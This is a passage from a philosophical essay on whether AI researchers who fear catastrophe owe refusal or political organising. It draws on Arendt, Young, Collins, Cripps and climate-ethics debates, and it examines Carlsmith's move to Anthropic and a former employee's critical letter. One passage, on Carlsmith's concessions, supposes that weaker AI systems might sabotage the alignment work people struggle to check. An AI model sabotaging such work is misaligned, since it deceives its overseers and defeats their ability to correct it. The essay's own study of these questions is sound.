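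The distinction is too sharp if it implies that people who refuse out of conscience care only about themselves. As Williams argued about integrity, a person can refuse to do something because of what it would do to others. Conscience also brings many people into politics. Arendt allowed for this, writing that conscientious objectors can enter public life when many of them happen to agree and decide to make themselves heard.

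She even thought that refusal could sometimes be a form of action. Berkowitz explains that when everyone else is swept along unthinkingly, people who stop to think become conspicuous by not joining in. This supports abstention only when other people can see it. A well-known scientist who publicly turns down a job at an AI company may make others think, but a student who never applies for one will hardly have that effect.

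### Whether powerlessness is an excuse

In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964), Arendt defends people who refused to take part but did nothing more. In Nazi Germany, every job of any public importance, from judge to sports journalist, required people to accept the regime's principles. Only those who withdrew from public life altogether could avoid being implicated in its crimes. After the war, many who had stayed in their posts called these people irresponsible.

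Arendt replied that people bear political responsibility only if they have at least some political power, so complete powerlessness is a valid excuse. She thought that recognising one's own powerlessness even takes a certain honesty, because illusions are more comfortable.

Arendt did not accept being replaceable as an excuse. Defendants in the postwar trials said that somebody else would have done the same work. She granted that this was true of the system, since a bureaucracy depends on being able to replace any of its members. But a court tries a person, and it then asks why he became a cog in the system or remained one. The same distinction applies to an AI researcher. The company may be able to replace her, but it cannot make her take the job or stop her from voting after she leaves.

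Most AI researchers are far from powerless in Arendt's sense. Those in democracies can criticise their governments in public, brief legislators and organise their colleagues, and they have more expertise and contacts than hundreds of millions of their fellow citizens. When a researcher says that she cannot stop the race, she usually means that she cannot control how it ends. Almost everyone who campaigns for a law also lacks control over the outcome, and lacking it is a much weaker excuse than having no political power.

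A researcher in an authoritarian country who would go to prison for campaigning has a much better excuse. A foreigner whose American visa depends on her employer is somewhere in between. She cannot vote where the company is based and may have to leave the United States if she loses her job. But she can still speak to officials in her own country, which may have to decide whether to join a treaty on AI.

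If AI systems take over most of the research, companies will have less to fear from a researchers' strike. But former researchers would still know how the companies make decisions, which would be useful to legislators until that knowledge went out of date.

Arendt also thought that refusal could be powerful. She rejected the idea that adults obey governments as children obey parents. In her view, adults who "obey" a government are supporting it, and no leader can achieve anything without such support. She therefore wanted to ask people who served a dictatorship why they supported it instead of why they obeyed. She said that if enough people withheld their support, they would have an effective weapon even without a rebellion. Her argument depends on numbers, as Thoreau's argument for mass refusal did, so one person who withholds support still has to find others who will do the same.

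### Young's social connection model

One former AI company employee did not know what to do after refusing, resigning and telling people. The American political theorist Iris Marion Young would have said to join with others. She developed her view by thinking about sweatshops. Gordon, in *Comments on Iris M. Young*, describes an early version of it as, in effect, applying Jaspers to the First World.

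In the 1990s and 2000s, activists handed out leaflets outside clothing shops and told customers to take responsibility for conditions in distant factories. Many customers found this absurd, since they had never met the workers, let alone mistreated them. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) follows the supply chain of the American retailer J.C. Penney in the Philippines. The retailer bought clothes from an American importer, which passed the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor to organise subcontractors, who ran factories and gave work to people at home. A factory owner near the bottom of such a chain could say that if he paid more, his competitors would undercut him and he would go bankrupt.

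Young calls the result a structural injustice. In such an injustice, many people and institutions, each pursuing their own goals under accepted rules, together put large groups under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power or abundance. Activists cannot solve the problem by closing one bad factory because, Young writes, two more are likely to open elsewhere for every one that closes.

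People usually assign responsibility by what Young calls the liability model. They blame someone whose voluntary act caused the harm and who knew enough about what he was doing. This works for a manager who hires thugs to beat workers, and Young wants him punished. It works badly for a shopper, because nobody can trace the harm to a particular purchase.

Responsibility can also come with a role, without implying fault. A teacher is responsible for her pupils, and the head of safety at an AI company is responsible for testing its models. Young's idea of political responsibility is closer to this than to blame. But a role usually comes with assigned tasks, which pass to a successor when someone leaves, whereas a person with political responsibility has to work out for herself what to do.

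Young calls her alternative the social connection model. Everyone who contributes by their actions to the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for changing them. She contrasts the model with liability in five ways:

- It does not isolate culprits. Convicting the factory manager leaves the brands and the shoppers with responsibilities of their own.
- It questions conditions that people normally take for granted. In the AI race, one such condition is that each company decides how much risk to impose on everybody else.
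- It is mainly forward-looking. The aim is to change a process that is still doing harm, and punishing people for the past is secondary.
- The responsibility is shared. Each person is partly responsible for the outcome, although nobody can identify her exact part in it.
- People can discharge it only through collective action. A shopper who boycotts sweatshops on her own does not change conditions in the factories.

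On Young's model, a researcher can fulfill her political responsibility only by working with other people to change the conditions under which AI companies compete. Refusing to build AI does not fulfill it, however much she gives up.

Young mentions one way to do this that fits the AI race well. If the state enforces minimum standards, an employer who wants to treat workers decently need not fear that a less scrupulous one will undersell him. A review of *Responsibility for Justice*, Young's last book, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests why such standards are not the government's job alone. The philosopher John Rawls gave citizens as a collective body the task of keeping society's basic institutions fair, and left individuals to pursue their own aims within them. The reviewer points out that the citizens and the individuals are the same people. A researcher who says that society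 should regulate AI is therefore partly responsible for getting it regulated.

The AI race differs from the clothing trade in what its participants know. Young was describing people who contribute to injustice out of habit, by following ordinary rules. Some AI researchers have thought about the danger for years and given numerical estimates of it. Her model still applies to them, but they have less claim to the innocence she grants shoppers. A person can be politically responsible for the race and also to blame for their own part in it.

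### When participation ends

Young's account has an advantage over Arendt's because it bases responsibility on participation, which crosses borders. A chip engineer in Taiwan and an AI researcher in London contribute to the same race, although they live under different governments. Young rejects the view that people owe each other justice only if they live under the same constitution.

But participation can end. Young does not say whether a shareholder in a clothing company is still responsible after she sells her shares. If she is not, a researcher might end her political responsibility for the AI race by resigning, selling her shares and no longer using AI. Thoreau would then be right, at least about people who can stop participating entirely.

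*Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) tries to clarify what sort of connection responsibility requires. The political theorist Maeve McKeown has proposed that everyone who takes part in the global economy shares responsibility for all the injustices in it. The researcher would still be responsible on this view, but it seems odd that she should owe political work on AI because she buys bread at a supermarket.

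Other critics think that being able to help can be enough to make someone responsible. Suppose that scientists who live entirely off the grid find a cheap way to end sweatshop labour. They would still seem to have a responsibility to tell people about it, even though they make their own clothes. Activists against the rhino horn trade are in a similar position, since few of them have ever bought rhino horn.

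A researcher who has quit still understands the company, so her ability to help is a more convincing reason for responsibility than participation is. Ability also explains why someone who never joined might owe something. Young would resist this, because she thought a duty to reduce suffering wherever one can would be far too demanding. Yet most of the factors she considers in deciding how much each participant should do are forms of ability.

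### Four measures of responsibility

People can share responsibility unequally. In a talk reported by the Carnegie Council, Young offered four measures to help people who cannot do everything decide where to put their energies. Power is how much a person can influence the process. Privilege is what she gains from it, and those gains often let her change her ways without much hardship. Interest is what she stands to gain from reform. Collective ability is her access to groups that can already act together, such as unions, churches and professional societies.

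The table applies the measures to four people.

| Person | Power | Privilege | Interest in changing the race | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who quit | Inside knowledge, public credibility | Savings, good job prospects | Survival | Former colleagues |
| Researcher who never joined | Technical expertise | A secure career | Survival | University, professional society |
| Company head | Sets the company's pace, can reach ministers | Wealth and status from the race | Survival, but profits may pull the other way | Staff, investors, other company heads |
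| Ordinary citizen | A vote, a little money | Useful products | Survival, perhaps a job | Union, party, campaign group |

The company head has by far the most responsibility because of his power. He may be right that his company cannot safely slow down alone, but he can tell a legislature what rules would let it slow down and offer terms to his rivals. He is more like a big clothing brand than a subcontractor close to bankruptcy. If he pays lobbyists to fight the rules he calls for in interviews, he is using his power to make the race worse.

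The researcher who quit has lost her influence over the company's decisions, but can now speak more freely, unless she signed an agreement that forbids it. She knows things legislators need to know, such as how a company behaves when a safety test might delay a release. This knowledge goes out of date, so she can do more in the year after she leaves than five years later. If she also owes something for her past work, she has two separate reasons to act, and testifying to legislators might address both.

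The researcher who never joined has nothing to make amends for, but her expertise makes her far better able to help than most citizens. She can tell a parliamentary committee whether a company's claim about its safeguards is plausible, and as an outsider she may be easier to believe than someone with shares in the company or a grievance against it. A biologist who turned down an AI company to study malaria has less to offer on AI, so by the same measures she would do better to work on problems in her own field.

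An individual citizen has little power, but bears the risk without receiving a salary or shares. Young thought that people in this position share responsibility too. Sweatshop workers know more than anyone about the harms they suffer, and reforms that leave them out often fail. That reasoning is weaker for AI, since most citizens have no special knowledge of how a model might go wrong. But they do know what risks they are willing to accept in exchange for faster cures, and nobody else can decide that for them.

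Young gives no formula for combining the measures. They still work well for comparing people, since it is hard to imagine a weighting under which the citizen owes more than the company head. They are less useful to a researcher who wants to know whether two evenings a month are enough.

### Nussbaum's objection

*Responsibility for Justice* came out after Young's death, with a foreword by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who admired the book but disagreed with Young about blame. Young wanted political responsibility to be forward-looking and free of blame. Nussbaum objects that people could then neglect it forever. Suppose a researcher resolves every January to do something about the AI race but has done nothing by December. If her responsibility only ever concerns the future, she still has a duty to act, but her past inaction never counts as a failure.

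Young thought that people should criticise those who do nothing, or who act in ways that make matters worse. But she distinguished this criticism from blame, perhaps as a teacher can tell a student to rewrite an essay without accusing him of anything. The distinction holds for someone who tried and failed, but it is hard to maintain for a researcher who has ignored her own resolution for five years when she could easily have kept it.

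A better reply is to accept the objection. A new chief executive of a company in financial trouble did not cause the trouble, but his position makes him responsible for dealing with it, and the owners can blame him if he ignores it. In the same way, a researcher can be innocent of the AI race and still become blameworthy for neglecting it. Young would lose little by agreeing, because her main claim is that the responsibility does not arise from guilt. Jaspers had already recognized this kind of failure. He held that even under the Nazis a cautious person could usually do something to help, and that people who had missed such chances out of passivity were morally guilty.

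It is still hard to say when someone starts to neglect their political responsibility. Young lets people largely decide how to meet their responsibilities and, to some extent, when. A consumer can reasonably campaign about sweatshops this year and housing the next. Someone who thinks AI companies may build superintelligence within a few years has less freedom to wait, because political work that starts after it is built may be useless.

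### Whether shared responsibility protects the powerful

Arendt's warning about guilt might also apply to responsibility. If everyone is responsible for the AI race, a company head can say that society must deal with it and carry on as before.

Young answers that her model adds to the liability model and does not replace it. A company head who deceives a regulator is guilty, however many other people contribute to the race. Where nobody has done anything like that, by her measure of power, the company head still has more responsibility than anyone else in the table. She also had a practical reason for not blaming people. People who are accused tend to defend themselves or look for someone else to accuse, and a movement may need their help.

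That is sensible advice for a campaigner who wants AI company employees to sign a petition. It is less convincing as a general rule, because some people act only when others blame them. Leaving out blame can also hide the choices people made, so it is safer to add political responsibility to blame than to replace blame with it. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model plays down the culpability of Americans for continuing the Iraq war when they re-elected George W. Bush. A voter who understood the danger of AI but supported a candidate opposed to all regulation, in order to protect her AI shares, would also be culpable, not just a participant in a structure.

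### Whether it asks too much

Most people in rich countries contribute to the harms of the clothing industry, the fishing industry and climate change. Suppose someone contributes to twenty such injustices and has five hours a week to spare. If she divided the time equally, each injustice would get fifteen minutes a week, too little to achieve much.

Young accepts that nobody can work on everything, and her four measures are meant to help people choose. Someone with five hours to give could spend them all on the problem where she can do the most. For a machine-learning researcher with friends at several AI companies, that problem is quite likely to be AI. A nurse might do more about conditions in hospitals, and she would not be neglecting her political responsibility if she did nothing about AI except vote.

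Some people cannot do even that much. A single parent with three badly paid jobs takes part in the clothing trade whenever she buys a shirt, but it would be cruel to criticise her for not campaigning about it. The philosopher Carol Gould objects that Young comes close to blaming victims when she extends responsibility to sweatshop workers, some of whom would lose their jobs or suffer violence if they protested. Young can reply that they may act later or in a safer way, but some of them will never have a safe opportunity.

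Participation is therefore not enough to make someone responsible in practice. Young's model needs exceptions for people who cannot act without ruining their lives, much like Arendt's excuse for the powerless, and for cases where other duties take priority. A former AI researcher who is caring for a dying parent has a good reason to do no political work this year, but finding politics unpleasant is not a good reason.

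## How a shared duty reaches one person

Only a group can stop the AI race, but the people who would have to stop do not form a group that can make decisions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind can each decide to delay a model, but the competitors and their staff as a whole have no board, no vote and nobody who can give orders. If they cannot hold a duty as a group, it is unclear what duty each person would have a share of.

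### Strangers who fail to organise

The American philosopher Virginia Held asked in 1970 whether a random collection of people can be morally responsible. In one of her cases, seven strangers are sitting in a subway car when one starts to strangle another. Working together, the other five could subdue him without serious injury, but they sit and watch. Held thinks they are responsible as a group, because any reasonable person could see what they should do.

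In a harder case, passers-by find a man trapped in a collapsed building and cannot agree on how to free him. Held would blame them for failing to organise themselves to choose a method, but not for failing to use a particular one, since none was obviously right.

AI researchers are more like the passers-by. Those who fear a catastrophe disagree about whether to seek a pause, a slower pace or a treaty, but on Held's view they are still responsible for setting up some way to decide. To be responsible, they do have to know that something needs doing. Schmid, who defends a version of Held's position, holds that strangers can be blamed for failing to team up only if they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing together. The subway passengers can all see the attack, but AI researchers disagree too much about the risk to share a view of the situation, so Held's argument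 has most force against those who already believe the risk is high.

Held later wrote that the responsibility of a random gathering is distributed among its members. Radenovic (2024) calls this wording careless, because people who calmly watch someone drown do not divide the responsibility among themselves. If they did, each could reduce their own blame by inviting more people to watch.

In *Collectives' duties and collectivization duties*, the philosopher Stephanie Collins argues that only moral agents can have a duty to act, and that a group needs enough structure to be a moral agent. She doubts that a mere crowd can have duties. In her view, each passenger in the subway car instead has his own duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act. A passenger who shouts "Help me hold him!" and gets no answer may have done all that this duty requires, even if the victim dies.

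In a later book, *Group duties*, Collins sorts groups by what their members share. The examples from the AI race are added here.

| Kind of group | What members share | Example | What each member owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination | No common goals or way of deciding | Rival companies and their staff | The best she can do, given what she expects others to do |
| Coalition | Goals | Researchers at several companies who want pacing | Her part in a joint pattern of action, presuming that others will do theirs |
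| Collective | Goals and a way of deciding | An AI company or a government | Using her role to get the collective to do its duty |

Only a collective has duties as a group, but what an individual owes changes when she finds others willing to act with her. A researcher who expects everyone else to carry on may correctly conclude that quitting would achieve little. If she finds 500 colleagues who also want to slow down, she has to consider what the 501 of them could do together.

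She can promise to stop if the other 500 do, which is a far smaller sacrifice than resigning first and hoping that they follow. Collins, in *Beyond Individualism*, argues that individuals have a duty to signal their willingness to coordinate with others when together they could do more good than the sum of their separate efforts. In an assurance game, where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, that signal may supply the missing trust.

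### A Sunday drive and a shared pasture

Philosophers have discussed this problem in most detail for climate change. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the American philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong considers a man who drives a gas-guzzling SUV on a sunny Sunday, just for fun. Sinnott-Armstrong surveys the moral principles that might forbid the drive and finds none that he can defend. The drive alone would not cause climate change, and skipping it would not prevent it. The University of Colorado's *Against Individual Responsibility (Sinnott-Armstrong)* compares burning a gallon of fuel to adding one drop of water to a flood a metre deep that covers 18.2 square kilometres. In this comparison, fifty years of weekly drives would add little more than half a cup.

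Sinnott-Armstrong thinks people, including the driver, have a duty to get their governments to act on climate change, for example by working for candidates who would change the law. Course notes from the College of Charleston illustrate his view with an unsafe bridge. If the government neglects the bridge, a citizen has a duty to press the government to repair it, but no duty to fill in one crack herself, even though the bridge would be safe if everyone filled in one.

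Another objection in the notes is that one letter to a senator seems to achieve as little as one cancelled drive, so if futility excuses the driver, it should also excuse people who stay out of politics. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong again conclude in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (2018) that nobody has shown the drive to be wrong, but that conclusion does not explain why politics is different.

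Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, considers herders who keep 100 animals on a shared pasture that cannot feed so many. A herder who adds an animal gets its full value and bears about a hundredth of the damage. If she removes one, she loses its full value and gets about a hundredth of the benefit, and a neighbour may replace it with one of his own. Johnson concludes that she has no duty to cut her herd alone. Her duty is first to work for an agreement that limits everyone's herds, and then to keep to it even when she could profit by cheating.

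When a herder removes a cow to spare the pasture, her neighbours' cattle can eat the grass she saves. Organising is different, according to Johnson, because the neighbours cannot take over the benefits of a meeting she calls. At the meeting she can also warn, bargain and propose penalties, whereas a herder who silently removes a cow tells the others almost nothing. The incentives that defeat lone restraint therefore do not automatically defeat organising, though one more organiser may still make no difference. In the AI race, for example, a company can hire lobbyists to undo a campaigner's work.

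Johnson admits that one case seems to count against his view. People throw pebbles onto an innocent man, and although no single pebble hurts him, the pile will eventually crush him. A person who holds back cannot save him, yet throwing a pebble still seems wrong. Johnson's main answer is that ordinary morality is already a collective agreement not to contribute to the death of the innocent, whereas herders have no such agreement about how many animals to graze. He would partly excuse someone who threw a pebble because a dictator threatened her family, but not someone who threw one for a reward.

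An AI researcher is like the herder because her kind of work was harmless until recently and there is no consensus that it has become wrong. But if she thinks the work has a 10% chance of killing everyone, she is closer to the pebble thrower. Ordinary morality already forbids her to help endanger people's lives for a salary, and she can usually earn a good one elsewhere.

### Hourdequin's reply

The environmental philosopher Marion Hourdequin agrees that people should work for a political solution to climate change, but thinks they should also reduce their own emissions. One of her arguments appeals to integrity, meaning that a person's commitments fit together in public and private life. Hedberg (2018), in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, compares a climate activist who ignores her own emissions to a plantation owner who calls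 for the abolition of slavery while keeping slaves. A researcher who lobbies for a slowdown in AI development while training the next model is open to the same criticism.

Hedberg makes an exception for people who already do everything one could reasonably expect of them. An activist may fly to give a speech if the speech prevents more emissions than the flight causes. Few capability researchers could claim this exception, because training a more powerful model is not a way to campaign against building one.

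Hourdequin also argues that no action is purely individual, since people influence those around them. She takes this idea partly from Confucius. As she explains to Marshall in *Environmental Ethics and Confucius*, Confucius thought it unconscionable to serve as an official in a deeply corrupt regime, but he also criticised people who fled society to keep themselves pure. He held no office and advised those who did. On this model, a researcher who condemns her company's work should quit her job but keep taking part in the debate about that work.

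In *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué* (2011), Johnson conceded a duty to make limited emissions reductions in support of organising, but not a duty to cut emissions to the level that would be sustainable if everyone did the same. Hourdequin replied in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2011) that restraint can change the problem itself, because people cooperate much more easily when they trust others to reciprocate. By then they disagreed mainly about how much one person's example achieves, which is a factual question. A driver's neighbours may never notice that she drives less, but everyone in an AI company would notice if the head of a training team stopped work.

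### Where the climate parallel fails

In the Colorado comparison, fifty years of Sunday drives contribute about one part in 140 billion of the flood. If five frontier AI companies each had 2,000 equally productive researchers, one researcher would contribute one part in 10,000 of their work. Her share of that work would be about 14 million times the driver's share of the flood, so the excuse that a contribution is too small to matter is far weaker for her.

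Sinnott-Armstrong's own account of causation also counts against her. He argues that a person who joins five others in pushing a car off a cliff with someone inside, when three would have been enough, is a cause of the death because he intends the harm and his act is unusual. People out for a Sunday drive intend no harm and do something very common. AI researchers also intend no harm, but their work is unusual, since hardly anyone in the world does it.

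Johnson limits his argument to cases in which no single user takes enough to damage the commons. An AI company that can build a dangerous system by itself is not such a case, so it cannot use his argument to show that it has no duty to hold back when others do not. Its employees cannot rely on that excuse either.

In another respect, refusing alone is less useful in AI than in the climate case. If nine-tenths of drivers stopped driving, emissions from driving would fall by roughly nine-tenths, and the world would benefit. If nine of ten AI companies stopped, the tenth could still build the system everyone feared. Their stopping would delay the danger, which may be valuable, but would not remove it. So each researcher has a stronger reason than a driver both to stop contributing and to seek rules that bind everybody.

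### Cripps's three duties

The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps starts from cases like Held's. Cripps, in *Climate Change, Collective Responsibility and Individual Duties*, asks what a holidaymaker should do when a child is drowning and most of the people on the beach would have to act together to save her. In a summary of her book *Climate Change and the Moral Agent* for the University of Edinburgh, she argues that people whose separate acts predictably combine to cause serious harm have a shared duty to organise and prevent it. If they fail to do so, each of them might have three kinds of duty:

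- A mimicking duty is a duty to do what a fair and effective collective scheme would have required, such as cutting one's own emissions.
- A promotional duty is a duty to try to bring about collective action.
- A direct duty is a duty to help victims or reduce the harm oneself.

Cripps argues that promotional duties come first, on grounds of effectiveness, efficiency and fairness, and that direct duties supplement them. She finds no convincing argument that mimicking duties are all that morality requires, or even that they come first. She still thinks cutting one's own emissions matters, partly because many people would dismiss a high-emitting campaigner as a hypocrite.

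Whether abstention is a mimicking duty depends on what the fair scheme would require. If the scheme banned advanced AI, a researcher who quit would be doing what the ban would have made her do. If it only required companies to slow their work, she might keep her job and work on models that advanced more slowly. She cannot mimic that scheme by herself, because the company sets the pace, and quitting would go further than the scheme requires.

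Abstention can also serve the other duties. An offer to stop if 500 colleagues stop is promotional, because it helps to create a group that can act. A researcher whose departure would seriously delay a reckless project reduces the danger directly by leaving. A graduate who quietly turns down a job offer does little of either, and by Cripps's ranking she has still not done most of what she owes.

The ranking is persuasive for the graduate, who gives up nothing useful by campaigning as well, but less so for someone whose work is itself dangerous. Suppose a senior researcher on a work visa leads a project that she believes could cause a catastrophe. If she quits, she must leave the country, and her campaign there will probably collapse. If promotional duties always outrank mimicking ones, she should keep working on the project.

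But Cripps is concerned with acts that would be harmless in isolation, and this researcher's work may not be. If it isn't, the researcher's reason to stop is the ordinary duty not to endanger people, which does not rank below campaigning. Lobbying for clean water on weekends does not entitle a factory owner to poison a river. Ranking campaigning first fits people who contribute little to the danger, but it becomes less reliable the more someone's own work adds to it.

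### "What if everyone refused?"

There would be no race if everyone refused to build advanced AI, as people who refuse often say, but it does not follow that each person ought to refuse. It would be disastrous if everyone refused to become a doctor, yet nobody has a duty to become one. Sinnott-Armstrong similarly argues that a person who thinks the government should raise taxes need not pay the extra money now.

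Defenders of the argument can describe the policy more carefully. Everybody could follow a policy of doing other work as long as there are enough doctors, without disaster. A policy of building advanced AI as long as others would build it anyway does poorly on the same test. If every researcher followed it, they would all build, and each would be right that the others would have done so without her. A better policy would be to build only until the others are willing to stop, and to tell them so. If everyone followed this policy and believed one another, the race would end.

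A more technical version of the argument comes from decision theory. Identical twins who think in exactly the same way will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, so each has a reason to choose as if choosing for both. If the competitors in the AI race were like the twins, a company could hold back on the grounds that the others would too.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied to this argument in November 2025, when he moved from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he points out that some competitors say they will charge ahead whatever anyone else does. They do not reason as a cautious company does, so the company cannot assume they would make the same choice. He concludes that Anthropic does not have to shut down unilaterally, even if every participant ought to agree not to race.

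He is right that one researcher's refusal does not stand for everyone's, but it may stand for some people's. If 300 of a company's 2,000 researchers think about the matter much as she does, she could treat her decision as one for all 300. In the earlier worked example, one resignation delayed the company by 1.4 hours. At that rate, 300 resignations would delay it by about 18 days, and probably longer, because the company would find it harder to replace each of 300 people than to replace one. The same reasoning applies to staying, because if she finds an excuse to remain, the other 299 have probably found it too.

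Carlsmith's reply doesn't justify ignoring politics either. He thinks this technology has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it anyway. He thinks the solution in principle is to enforce restraint until people know far more about how to build it safely. A law can impose that restraint even on competitors who would not follow anyone's example.

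### How much is enough

Johnson describes the duty to organise as "imperfect", a term he takes from Kant, because nobody can specify exactly how much time and effort it requires. The philosopher Liam Murphy suggests an upper limit, because he thinks it is unfair to ask anyone to do more than she would have to if everybody else did their part.

Suppose a campaign for a binding law needs 200,000 hours of expert help, and 10,000 researchers could provide it. Each researcher's fair share is 20 hours. If only 1,000 are willing, each of them still owes only 20 hours under Murphy's limit, and the campaign gets a tenth of what it needs. To meet the full need, each of the 1,000 would have to give 200 hours, or about four hours a week for a year.

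The extra 180 hours are unfair to the researchers who act, but that is the fault of the 9,000 who do nothing. The people a catastrophe would kill are not to blame for it, and it would be strange if they lost their protection because other researchers did not do their share. Murphy's limit also concerns duties to help others, so it does not cover what someone owes for having helped to create the danger.

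Cripps instead sets the limit by how much a person would have to sacrifice. She would not require anyone to live on the breadline or abandon her family for the climate, though she thinks we might reasonably blame people for not giving up a Starbucks cappuccino habit. Four hours a week falls between these extremes and does not seem too much for a well-paid researcher without heavy family duties. But no plausible duty would require her to work all 200,000 hours alone if no one else were willing, since that would take a hundred working years.

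The right amount also depends on what other people are doing. *Participatory Moral Reasons* starts from the familiar idea that when others are doing something worthwhile together, one has a reason to join them on the same terms. A researcher has more reason to give her 20 hours once a campaign exists that can use them. Before that, someone has to do the more tiring work of starting it.

Researchers might divide the work, with some refusing to build AI and others campaigning. This makes sense if the two groups help each other, for example if those who quit brief those who lobby, but less sense if a researcher who has quit assumes that somebody else is campaigning. Johnson thinks restraint by one person can even be wrong when it replaces organising. Campaigners cannot use other people's refusals to excuse their own dangerous work.

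Whether a researcher still owes political work after leaving the industry also depends on why she owed it. Kahn argues in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm* that people who would otherwise contribute to a shared harm must, as a reasonable precaution, try to establish a collective solution. Like the responsibility in Young's model, this duty may end when a researcher leaves the industry for good. Johnson's more general duty to promote the common good would still apply to her.

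Expertise adds to the duty in two ways. Held and Schmid argue that people become responsible for failing to organise only when they know enough about what needs doing, and researchers may know this years before the public does. Their first task is therefore to explain the danger, so that other people can take part in the decision. Experts are also harder to replace in politics than in a large company. If 200 people can explain to a legislator how a safety test works but only ten are willing to, an eleventh matters more than one more employee among 2,000.

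A researcher who hands out leaflets is no more useful than anyone else who does. Her expertise, like the power and connections in Young's four measures, is mainly a reason to choose certain tasks, and it may not require her to spend more hours on them. One reader objected to Carlsmith's move on similar grounds, saying he could have a great effect as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an international treaty. That may be true of a philosopher who writes well for the public, but a brilliant engineer who dislikes meetings might do more by checking the technical claims in someone else's testimony.

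## Staying inside to reduce harm

Carlsmith joined Anthropic instead of becoming a lobbyist. He went there to help write the document that describes how the company's AI model, Claude, should think and behave. His essay about the decision is probably the fullest defence of working at a company that one believes may cause a catastrophe.

### Carlsmith's case for joining

The essay is not written as a formal argument, but its reasoning comes down to four steps:

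1. Other companies will probably try to build superintelligence whether or not Anthropic does.
2. Frontier AI companies can do useful things that outsiders cannot do as well, and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them.
3. Even if Anthropic does more harm than good, one employee's work there can do more good than harm.
4. Someone who works there can still support a coordinated halt to the development of superintelligence.

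The argument depends heavily on the claim that others will build advanced AI anyway, because Carlsmith rejects the usual argument that medical cures and economic growth justify the present risk. He thinks even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years for safety research to advance.

The useful things he has in mind include studying how frontier models misbehave, publishing the evidence, and lobbying for good regulation. A company could also use its AI systems for alignment research once they are good enough at it. He is wary of expecting Anthropic to do any of this if it would cripple its business. Still, he thinks the AI industry would be worse without Anthropic. He notes that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, and admits that he is less sure of his conclusion than he would like to be.

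He does not think his decision depends on that answer. As a first approximation, a new employee will strengthen whatever the employer is already doing, so joining a harmful company will usually do harm. But a particular job can be an exception. He knows safety researchers at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and thinks they are right to be there. He gives no general rule for identifying such exceptions.

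He thinks the main purpose of a halt is to buy time, and that somebody has to use that time to learn how to make AI safe. Companies can also make a halt more likely by sharing credible evidence of danger.

### What he concedes

Carlsmith sees a double-digit chance that this technology causes a catastrophe, including a serious chance that Anthropic itself causes one, and he wants everyone who works there to face this directly. He believes that no company has an adequate plan. The best plan he knows of is to hope that aligning superintelligence is easy or, if it isn't, to have weaker AI systems work out how to do it. People would have little experience with those systems and would struggle to check their work, which the systems might be sabotaging. They would also be in a hurry, with no chance to learn from a fatal mistake.

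Carlsmith adds that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person. One reader commented that his essay reads like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Another replied that Carlsmith finds the objections weaker than his critics do.

His concessions concern what a sensible world would allow, so they do not contradict his conclusion about what one person should do in the actual world. But they make his defence of Anthropic depend on the claim that others would build superintelligence anyway, which is a weaker justification if Anthropic's conduct is part of why they race.

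### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders defend the company itself in a similar way, with what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Anthropic has to stay near the front to set standards that its rivals feel pressure to match, since few people copy a company that is far behind.

Some evidence supports the idea that staying inside can reduce harm. According to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Anthropic's responsible scaling policy seems to have influenced its rivals. The policy set out which precautions the company would take as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within about a year.

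However, a company can change rules it sets for itself. Zarkesh (2026) points out in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that Anthropic has since dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause capability work under certain conditions. Rivals that copied the policy may copy this change too.

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and quit about three months before publishing the letter in November 2026. Zarkesh accepts that the founders sincerely thought the world would be better off if the people developing AI understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them. But Zarkesh worries that, by this reasoning, if Anthropic is the company most likely to do good, then altruism itself is a reason to keep it ahead, and any safety measure that might lose it the lead starts to look harmful.

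On this account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research. It later planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable.

Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith considered the complaint that the company had broken an early commitment not to push the frontier. He replied that it had made sacrifices to avoid doing so, which suggests its reluctance was real, and that giving up a real reluctance is different from breaking a promise. This fairly answers the charge of dishonesty, but Zarkesh's criticism does not depend on anyone having lied, because a company can honestly give up one restraint after another.

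The letter also credits Anthropic with bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work, sacrifices that are hard to explain if the company cares only about winning. Zarkesh still finds the company's overall effect hard to justify, because it has pushed the frontier forward, put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and helped Chinese developers, who train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones. The letter does not estimate the size of these effects, so it cannot show that Anthropic has done more harm than good, though it is better evidence of how people inside the company think.

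### Why a careful company may distrust its rivals

Anthropic's case for moving fast depends largely on its rivals being less trustworthy. Zarkesh argues that this gives the company a reason to keep thinking badly of them. If employees came to see OpenAI as reasonably careful, they would find it harder to justify moving so fast themselves. People who see themselves as altruists find it especially painful to consider that their work may have made the world worse.

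The assurance game shows how much damage this could do. With the payoffs in the first section, a company does best to hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Suppose the evidence supports 60%, but the employees' wish to justify their work lowers their estimate to 45%. The company then races, and so does its rival once it sees this. Each gets 2, when both would have got 4 by holding back. The company will also feel that it was right, since its rival did race.

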